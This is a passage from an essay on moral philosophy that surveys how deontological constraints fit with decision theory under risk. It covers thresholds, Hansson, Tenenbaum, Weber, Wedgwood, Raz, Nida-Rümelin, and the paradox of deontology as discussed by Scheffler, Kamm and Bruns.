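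The other change would give moral weight to sunk costs. Ordinary expected utility theory considers only what can still happen, so after Agnes has shot one skier, the risk that he was innocent doesn't affect her next choice. Someone who limits her total risk would still count it, because she thinks it has used up part of her limit. The case for counting sunk costs is stronger in morality than it was for Rhoda, who cared only about money, because a person may reasonably care whether she has already wronged someone, even if she can no longer change it.

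One alternative is to have separate principles for separate areas of life, such as helping people and harming them. Lazar is sceptical, because someone who doesn't know whether her act will help or harm won't know which principle to apply. Lazar also gives a practical reason for developing a general theory. Engineers build artificial agents on probability theory and decision theory, so without a deontological decision theory, future artificial agents will all be consequentialists.

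### Risks as part of a practice

Sven Ove Hansson is sceptical of any approach based on expected utility. In 2003, he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, Agnes may drive past a pedestrian because he may drive too, and because he benefits from living in a society with buses and ambulances. She may not pull the trigger of a gun aimed at him for fun, even if the chance of it going off is only one in 100 million, because nobody runs such risks for his benefit.

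In the doctoral thesis *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson does not say what makes a risk part of such a system. The thesis compares moral philosophers to early map-makers, who filled in unexplored country by intuition until they could use trigonometry. Psychologists have found that our intuitions about risk are often confused, so Lee-Stronach thinks moral philosophers need formal methods too. The objection is reasonable. Hansson's proposal also gives Agnes no obvious help on the mountain, since there is no shared practice of shooting skiers.

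Contractualists, who hold that a moral rule must be one that no individual could reasonably reject, face a related difficulty. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, each person may gladly accept a rule that allows driving, just as someone may cycle to the shops to save half an hour although walking is slightly safer. But the rule will almost certainly lead to a few deaths so that many people can save time, and the victims could object afterwards that many small conveniences do not outweigh a life. Contractualists disagree about whether to assess objections from people's position before the event or after it.

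### A different act

Imposing a risk on someone may also wrong them. Suppose Ben recklessly fires a gun near Clara and misses. A deontologist may think that he has wronged her, although she is unharmed. Expected utility theory cannot easily represent this, because it assigns the outcome "Clara is unharmed" the same utility however likely she was to be hit. We could describe the outcome as "Clara is unharmed after a one in six chance of being shot", but the probability would then be part of the outcome and, as with Pettigrew's redescription of Rhoda's prizes, we could no longer ask how good the outcome would be if it were certain.

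Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption behind all these proposals, that a moral theory should account for risk by multiplying some value by a probability. He calls this the multiplicative model and counts thresholds as a version of it. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, such as an investor. But on the kind of deontology Tenenbaum defends, the rule "Do not kill" governs what people do intentionally. It does not require Agnes to kill as rarely as possible, so she has no quantity to multiply by a probability.

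Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities matter. In his example, a driver could save days by crossing farmland where children often play, but his truck is too tall for him to see them. He may not cross, and obviously may not cross in July, when the children are on holiday and more likely to be there. In the harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them off the land, he should cross if he is carrying food to a famine and might arrive too late by road. These verdicts show that less danger to the children, or a better chance of helping the hungry, can make crossing permissible and never makes it wrong, but they don't show that he must weigh the two by multiplying probabilities by values.

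Tenenbaum's alternative is that risk changes which act a person performs, rather than the probability of a single act of killing. A driver who crosses land where children may be playing performs a different act from one who has every reason to think the land is empty, and different rules can apply to the two acts. This matches how people usually think about danger, since they call an act careless or reckless without working out its expected utility.

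It does not solve the skiers' problem. If driving across a field is reckless when children are likely enough to be there, two crossings may each fall just short of reckless, while a driver who plans both takes a reckless risk. Tenenbaum can say that carrying out the whole plan is itself an intentional act, to which a stricter rule may apply. He would then have to explain why the driver may make either crossing but not both, and Jackson and Smith asked defenders of a threshold for the same explanation.

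## Can acting on principle be rational without a ranking of outcomes?

Most attempts to represent Agnes's rule start from the expected utility formula. Some writers instead ask first what makes an action rational, and only then what role weighing outcomes plays.

### Weber's two kinds of rational action

In *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920, Max Weber sorted actions into four types: calculating means to ends, acting on principle, acting from emotion and acting from habit. People act on principle when they do what duty, honour or a religious calling seems to demand. Weber called the first two types rational.

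A person who acts on principle and one who lashes out in anger both act for the sake of the act itself, not its result. For Weber, the difference is that the principled person has consciously worked out what she values and consistently organises her conduct around it. By this standard Agnes, who will never kill an innocent person, is rational if she has thought her rule through and keeps to it when frightened or tempted, but would be irrational if she broke it in a rage.

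Weber added that from the standpoint of calculation, acting for an act's own value is always irrational, and more so the more absolute the value, because the person pays less attention to the consequences. He was classifying conduct, not recommending any, so he did not need to say which standpoint Agnes should take. Someone who calls her irrational can accept everything he said. His standard is also easy to meet, since a fanatic who has thought out a hideous creed and lives by it consistently meets it as well as Agnes does.

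### Money for sacred things

In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki reported experiments on people's commitment to such values in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They surveyed about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each participant heard about a hypothetical peace deal in which their own side gave up something many people regard as sacred. For the settlers this was land, and for the refugees it was the right to return to their families' former homes. The researchers randomly chose which participants heard only about this compromise, which heard that their side would also receive a material benefit, such as money, and which heard that the enemy would give up something sacred in return.

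Among participants who regarded the issue as sacred, the material offer increased support for violent opposition to the deal. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side, which brought no material gain, reduced that support.

If money is good and nothing else changes, adding money to a deal can't make it worse for someone who ranks deals by what they bring. So these participants were not ranking the deals simply by land, peace and income. A defender of expected utility can reply, consistently with the experiments, that the money turns a painful concession into a sale, and that selling something sacred is a worse outcome than giving it up.

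The results do not show that the participants were rational either. A principle against trading the land explains why money would fail to soften someone's opposition, but not why it would harden it, unless we add another factor, such as the insult of being offered a price. Weber would have wanted to know whether the participants were acting on a considered conviction or from anger, and the results are consistent with both.

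*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that their support for violence had more to do with their sense of meaning and justice than with any improvement it might bring to their circumstances. The study describes such conflicts as straying from a rational process of carefully weighing costs and benefits. Researchers can discover that people stray from this process, but a survey can't settle whether doing so is irrational, because that depends on what rationality is.

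### Preferences and the reasons for them

Decision theorists cannot settle this question from the axioms alone, since they mostly take a person's ends as given. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard this as a deeper problem than any dispute about the axioms. They are writing for researchers who try to align AI systems with human values and usually represent those values as preferences to satisfy. They argue that expected utility theory covers instrumental rationality but not value rationality. People can use it to work out how to satisfy their preferences, and it limits how those preferences may fit together. But it gives no guidance on how to value human and animal lives, when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency, or how much weight to give expected utility theory itself.

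Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people form their preferences from their values and reasons. They conclude that developers should design an AI system to meet standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. A user may want something that a good assistant would not do.

Decision theorists who deliberately set ends aside need not see this as an objection, but it is a problem for anyone who infers "she is rational" from "her preferences are coherent" without further comment. It does not show that a person with reasonable ends may do anything other than maximise expected utility, which would require an account of how reasons bear on what she does.

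### Maximising goodness

Wedgwood's account in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* stays close to decision theory. He accepts that a rational choice maximises some expected value, but denies that this value is utility in the sense of a measure of how strongly the agent prefers things. He argues that no ordinary mental state can do what decision theorists need preferences to do.

If preferring one thing to another means liking it more, a rational person's preferences may not form a single ranking, because her likings can conflict. She may look forward to reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover because it will be illuminating, and also dread it because of the hundreds of pages of earnest argument.

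To prefer something may also mean to choose it. Nora, who cannot rank the army and the priesthood, considers either eligible. If she is also offered a better-paid army post, the original army post is no longer eligible, but the priesthood still is. If preferring is choosing, she now prefers the priesthood to the original post, although she did not before. No fixed set of utilities can represent this change.

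Finally, preferring one thing to another may mean judging it better. But if Jill, the physician in Jackson's case, were 90% sure that drug B was the cure, she would think B probably better than drug A and should still prescribe A. She should choose according to how much goodness she can expect from each option. We could define "preferring" an option as expecting more goodness from it, and her preferences would then be transitive and obey independence. But they would not help explain her choice, because her beliefs about goodness would already explain it.

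Wedgwood also answers Gustafsson's defence of completeness, which treats a preference as only a disposition to arrive at a ranking. He argues that dispositions are not subject to such strict requirements. Someone may be disposed to be 70% confident that it will rain and also disposed to be 40% confident that it will not. She is irrational only if she has both degrees of confidence at once. Actual preferences may be subject to strict requirements, but the representation theorems require infinitely many of them, and a human mind can hold only finitely many.

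It is not obvious which kind of goodness a rational person should maximise, because she may reasonably choose 100 units of any ordinary good for certain over an even chance of 201 units or nothing. Wedgwood therefore introduces a special kind of goodness, which he calls choiceworthiness. It is a property of courses of action. Two courses of action may be unranked in choiceworthiness, and how choiceworthy each one is can depend on what else is available.

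On this view, Agnes is rational if, given reasonable beliefs about what is worth doing, she expects keeping her rule to be the most choiceworthy option. She would be irrational if she expected another option to be better but did what she most felt like doing instead. Getting what one wants does not make one rational, so a murderer is no more rational for being efficient.

This allows that Agnes may be rational, but Wedgwood says that the notion of choiceworthiness must be designed specifically for a theory of rational choice, and that working it out will take much more investigation. If "choiceworthy" just meant "what a rational person would choose", anyone could defend any rule by calling it choiceworthy, much as we can redescribe any principle as a utility function. To help Agnes, he would need to explain, without appealing to what a rational person would choose, why sparing an innocent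 person is worth choosing even when more people die as a result.

### Reasons without ends

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that there is no separate norm of taking the means to our ends. Such a norm seems to be the safest part of the common definition, and even philosophers who think that reason can criticise our ends usually accept it.

He first argues that people can have a reason to take the means to something that is not their end. Annabel cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old child. She surely has a reason to feed the child, and so she has a reason to buy food. But a man who has decided to kill someone has no reason to buy poison.

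Yet a person who ignores the means to her own ends does seem irrational. Suppose a woman has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but doesn't ever intend to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not she should have the car. The usual explanation, again, is that she must either take the means or give up the end. Raz objects that if she has a reason to do one or the other, she has a reason to make the offer, because making it is one way of complying. By the same argument, the killer has a reason to buy the poison, the conclusion the explanation was meant to avoid. Its defenders can reply that the requirement only limits which attitudes fit together and is not a reason for doing anything. But then they need to explain why anyone should care about meeting it.

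Raz's own explanation, which builds on work by Michael Bratman, is that the fault lies in how the woman's mind is working. Someone who keeps dropping things may often fail to achieve his ends, but he is clumsy, not irrational. Our rational capacities are those we use to recognise what calls for a response and to respond to it, including the ability to reach a decision and stick to it.

We use the same capacities to adopt ends as to take means to them. One teacher believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but does not. Another does care, and thinks detailed comments on essays are essential to good teaching, but never writes any. Both are weak-willed, the first about an end and the second about a means, and Raz thinks they fail by the same standard. If so, someone who defines rationality as taking suitable means to one's ends has mistaken one use of a more general ability for the whole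 ability.

By this standard, Agnes is rational if she recognises a good reason not to kill and responds properly to it and to any opposing reasons. She does not need a ranking of outcomes to do this. She would be irrational if she dithered until the chance to help had passed, gave in to pressure against her own judgement, or refused to reconsider her rule when she had good cause to.

Raz is also unusually tolerant of inconsistency. Someone who discovers that her beliefs contradict each other learns that at least one of them is false, but she could have guessed that anyway. She cannot infer from the contradiction alone which belief to give up, or that she should give up any. If this is also true of preferences, the man who paid $3 to return to his original university post has no reason to change any particular preference merely because his preferences are circular. This is harder to accept,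 because his preferences have already cost him money, whereas a contradiction among someone's beliefs may never affect what she does.

### Acts as parts of a pattern

Julian Nida-Rümelin agrees with Raz that moral and practical reasons should be judged by a single standard. In *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik* (2005), he rejects any division between moral and ordinary rationality, such as the one he finds in Kant. Telling someone "You should do x, but it is irrational to do x!" is not a convincing way to recommend x. He holds that moral action is one kind of rational action, and that an action with the best reasons in its favour cannot be irrational. Since some moral actions are not rational by the consequentialist standard, he concludes that the standard is wrong. A critic could reply that the reasons for such actions are never the best ones.

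His main example is a person who obeys the commandment not to steal. Suppose she wants to help a student and could steal a rare edition of a textbook, buy a cheap one or do nothing.

| Act | Result | Her ranking of the results | Her ranking of the acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the rare edition | The student has the rare edition | 1st | 3rd |
| Buy the cheap edition | The student has the cheap edition | 2nd | 1st |
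| Do nothing | The student has no book | 3rd | 2nd |

Both rankings are complete and transitive, and she would admit that the student would be best off with the stolen book. But decision theorists usually identify an act with the probabilities of its consequences. Since each result here is certain, they treat stealing the book as the same thing as the student's having it, so the theory cannot represent someone who ranks the two differently. Nida-Rümelin thinks it is unacceptable to exclude her by definition.

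Nida-Rümelin's solution is to apply the axioms to the agent's ranking of acts. She then maximises what he calls subjective value, although she does not choose the act with the best consequences. Consequentialising would instead count the theft as part of the outcome and rank that outcome lower. Both methods imply that she should not steal, but only Nida-Rümelin's lets her also say that stealing would have the better result. He allows exceptions, since a starving person may be justified in stealing.

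A ranking of acts does not explain why she ranks them as she does. Nida-Rümelin explains this through what he calls structural rationality, the idea that an act can be rational because it belongs to a pattern of conduct the agent endorses. *Structural Rationality and Coherentism* gives the example of a smoker. By his own valuation, even counting the pleasure of smoking, his life will go better the sooner he quits. He could still enjoy the next cigarette, and he needs self-control to refuse it. In *Weakness of Will*, Nida-Rümelin (2019) describes weakness of will as choosing what is best at a single point when that choice is structurally irrational. A strong-willed person does at each point what she has recognised as rational within the pattern.

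The smoker does not show that we need a new theory, because a consequentialist who looks beyond the moment will also advise him to refuse the next cigarette if his life as a whole will go better without it. People who act on social roles are a better case. A conscientious examiner reads the last script of the day as carefully as the first because this is what examiners do, and she may never have compared the results with those of skimming. *Structural Rationality and Other Essays on Practical Reason* (2019) argues that such actions do not count as irrational just because nobody can find a maximising rule behind them.

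Agnes is structurally rational if refusing to kill is part of a way of living that she endorses. She would be irrational if she endorsed the rule in general but made an exception whenever one looked attractive. Gauthier defended keeping agreements on the grounds that being disposed to keep them benefits the agent, but Agnes can endorse her way of living for reasons unrelated to her own advantage.

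One difficulty is that every act fits many patterns. Someone who sees a wallet on a café table and doesn't take it may be following the rule "never steal" or the rule "never steal when people are watching". We can't tell which rule she ought to follow by checking whether her conduct forms a pattern, because it does in either case. A family that pursues a feud for generations also follows a pattern, and may endorse it wholeheartedly, so Nida-Rümelin needs the endorsement to rest on good reasons. He argues in *Die Vielfalt guter Gründe und die Theorie praktischer Rationalität* that there are many kinds of good reason, and that a theory of rationality must be compatible with this even if it corrects some of our everyday reasoning. But the critics of constraints deny that there is a good reason for Agnes's rule.

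### Why not minimise violations?

Many people who believe in constraints accept the doctrine, which goes back to St Paul, that one should not do evil so that good will come of it. Michael Otsuka begins *Are deontological constraints irrational?* (2011) with this doctrine, which forbids sending a worker to certain death to repair the broadcast of a World Cup match that a billion people are enjoying. Otsuka points out that a utilitarian, following John Stuart Mill, could forbid this too by holding that no quantity of trivial pleasure adds up to as much as one serious harm. A better test of whether constraints are irrational is therefore a case in which the same serious harm is at stake on both sides.

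Bruns (2021) describes such a case in *The Paradox of Deontology*. You could murder your rich uncle and give his money to charity. If you don't, James will murder two uncles of his own, each half as rich, for the same purpose. According to common-sense morality, you still must not murder your uncle. But if murder is so bad, why is it wrong to commit one murder to prevent two?

Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, argues that this question troubles even people who reject consequentialism, because it relies on a form of reasoning that everybody uses, which he calls maximising rationality. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to take the first option. Anyone who objects to murder seems to accept that it would be better if there were none, yet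 the constraint requires you to act in a way that results in more murders.

Philippa Foot tried to answer the charge by denying that the murder of your uncle would lead to a better state of affairs. On her view, a benevolent person aims at good results only within the limits set by justice, and outside those limits the phrase "better state of affairs" has no clear meaning. Scheffler replies that we do understand the phrase there. People often describe a moral dilemma by saying that they could bring about a better result only by violating someone's rights. The charge also doesn't depend on the phrase, since we can count the murders instead.

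You might say instead that your goal is to commit no murders yourself, and that you have no further goal of reducing murder. An egoist can make a similar reply. She thinks everyone should pursue their own advantage, and there is no paradox if pursuing hers leaves other people less able to pursue theirs. Scheffler doubts that a believer in constraints can reply this way. If murder did not matter from any point of view beyond the murderer's, it would be hard to explain why someone should refrain from a murder that would benefit him. If it does matter from a wider point of view, your goal of not committing murder looks like part of a larger goal, and it seems odd to achieve the part at the expense of the whole.

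None of the three accounts of rationality shows by itself that sparing your uncle is rational. Wedgwood's allows it if it is the most choiceworthy thing to do, Nida-Rümelin's if you have good reason to endorse a life without murder, and Raz's if your reason not to kill is undefeated. Raz adds that we respect valuable things both by not harming them and by protecting them from harm, and here you cannot do both. None of the accounts requires you to rank outcomes, but you still need a reason for putting your uncle first.

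According to Scheffler, to reconcile the constraint with maximising rationality, such a reason must appeal to more than the badness of the acts the constraint forbids. Otherwise, a defender has to show that rationality includes more than maximising and that the constraint has a place in the rest of it. He does not think it is enough that constraints seem natural, because the argument against them seems natural too.

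### What you owe your uncle

Robert Nozick based constraints on the Kantian principle that people may not be sacrificed or used for the ends of others without their consent. He called them side-constraints because they limit how you may pursue your goals rather than adding another goal.

This partly supplies the reason Scheffler asks for. Your uncle can object that his life is not yours to take, even to save two others. James's uncles can make the same objection to James, but not to you. They can ask you for help, and you should give it if you can do so without murdering anyone. You are therefore choosing between one man's claim not to be killed and two men's claims to be rescued, rather than between breaking a rule once and breaking it twice. It is reasonable to think that a claim to be rescued does not include a right to have someone else killed.

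Bruns argues that the charge has two parts, and that a reply to one can make the other worse. The "rationality paradox" is the puzzle of how it can make sense to object to murder without trying to minimise it. One could solve it by saying that each of us should make sure our own conduct is moral before attending to anything else. But this runs into the "value paradox", which is that it seems inappropriate to be so concerned with one's own moral record when two lives are at stake.

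Concern for one's own record also gives the wrong answer in cases like those Frances Kamm has discussed. Suppose you have poisoned five people and now regret it, and you can save them only by killing a sixth for his organs. You would then have killed one person instead of five. Most people who believe in constraints think you still must not kill him, so their objection cannot be that killing him would add to your killings.

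Kamm's own explanation, which Bruns develops, is that constraints express the moral status of the people they protect. A person is inviolable to the extent that others may not harm her, even for good purposes. If you were permitted to kill your uncle to prevent two murders, it would be permissible to kill anyone, including James's uncles, for that purpose. If you are not permitted to kill him, James still murders his uncles, but he does something to them that nobody may do to anyone. Bruns gives this status priority over what happens to people.

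James's uncles may reasonably ask what good their status does them. Critics add that if you were permitted to kill one person to prevent two murders, people would gain a different status, because others could do more to save them. A defender of constraints has to explain why inviolability matters more than this other status. Perhaps, too, it would be good to be inviolable, but we are not. Still, the argument from status explains your refusal by something about your uncle, not by your wish to avoid doing wrong yourself. It also makes the refusal coherent, because you do not honour his status by preventing as many murders as you can.

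*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* raises a further problem for people who think constraints give each person a separate goal. If you persuade a neighbour not to commit one murder that would prevent two, you make the world worse without advancing your own goal of not committing murder, much like an egoist who encourages others to be selfish.

Unlike the egoist, someone who bases constraints on the victim's status thinks that everybody owes it to your uncle not to murder him, so she has a reason to want your neighbour to respect this as well. But suppose your neighbour is about to murder your uncle and she can't affect what happens. If she hopes that he will refrain, she is hoping for an outcome with two murders in it, but if she hopes that he will go ahead, she is hoping that someone will do what she believes nobody may do. She could coherently hope that he goes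 ahead while refusing to commit the murder herself, because her hope does not wrong your uncle and the murder would. She would then have a reason not to tell your neighbour about her principle before he acts.
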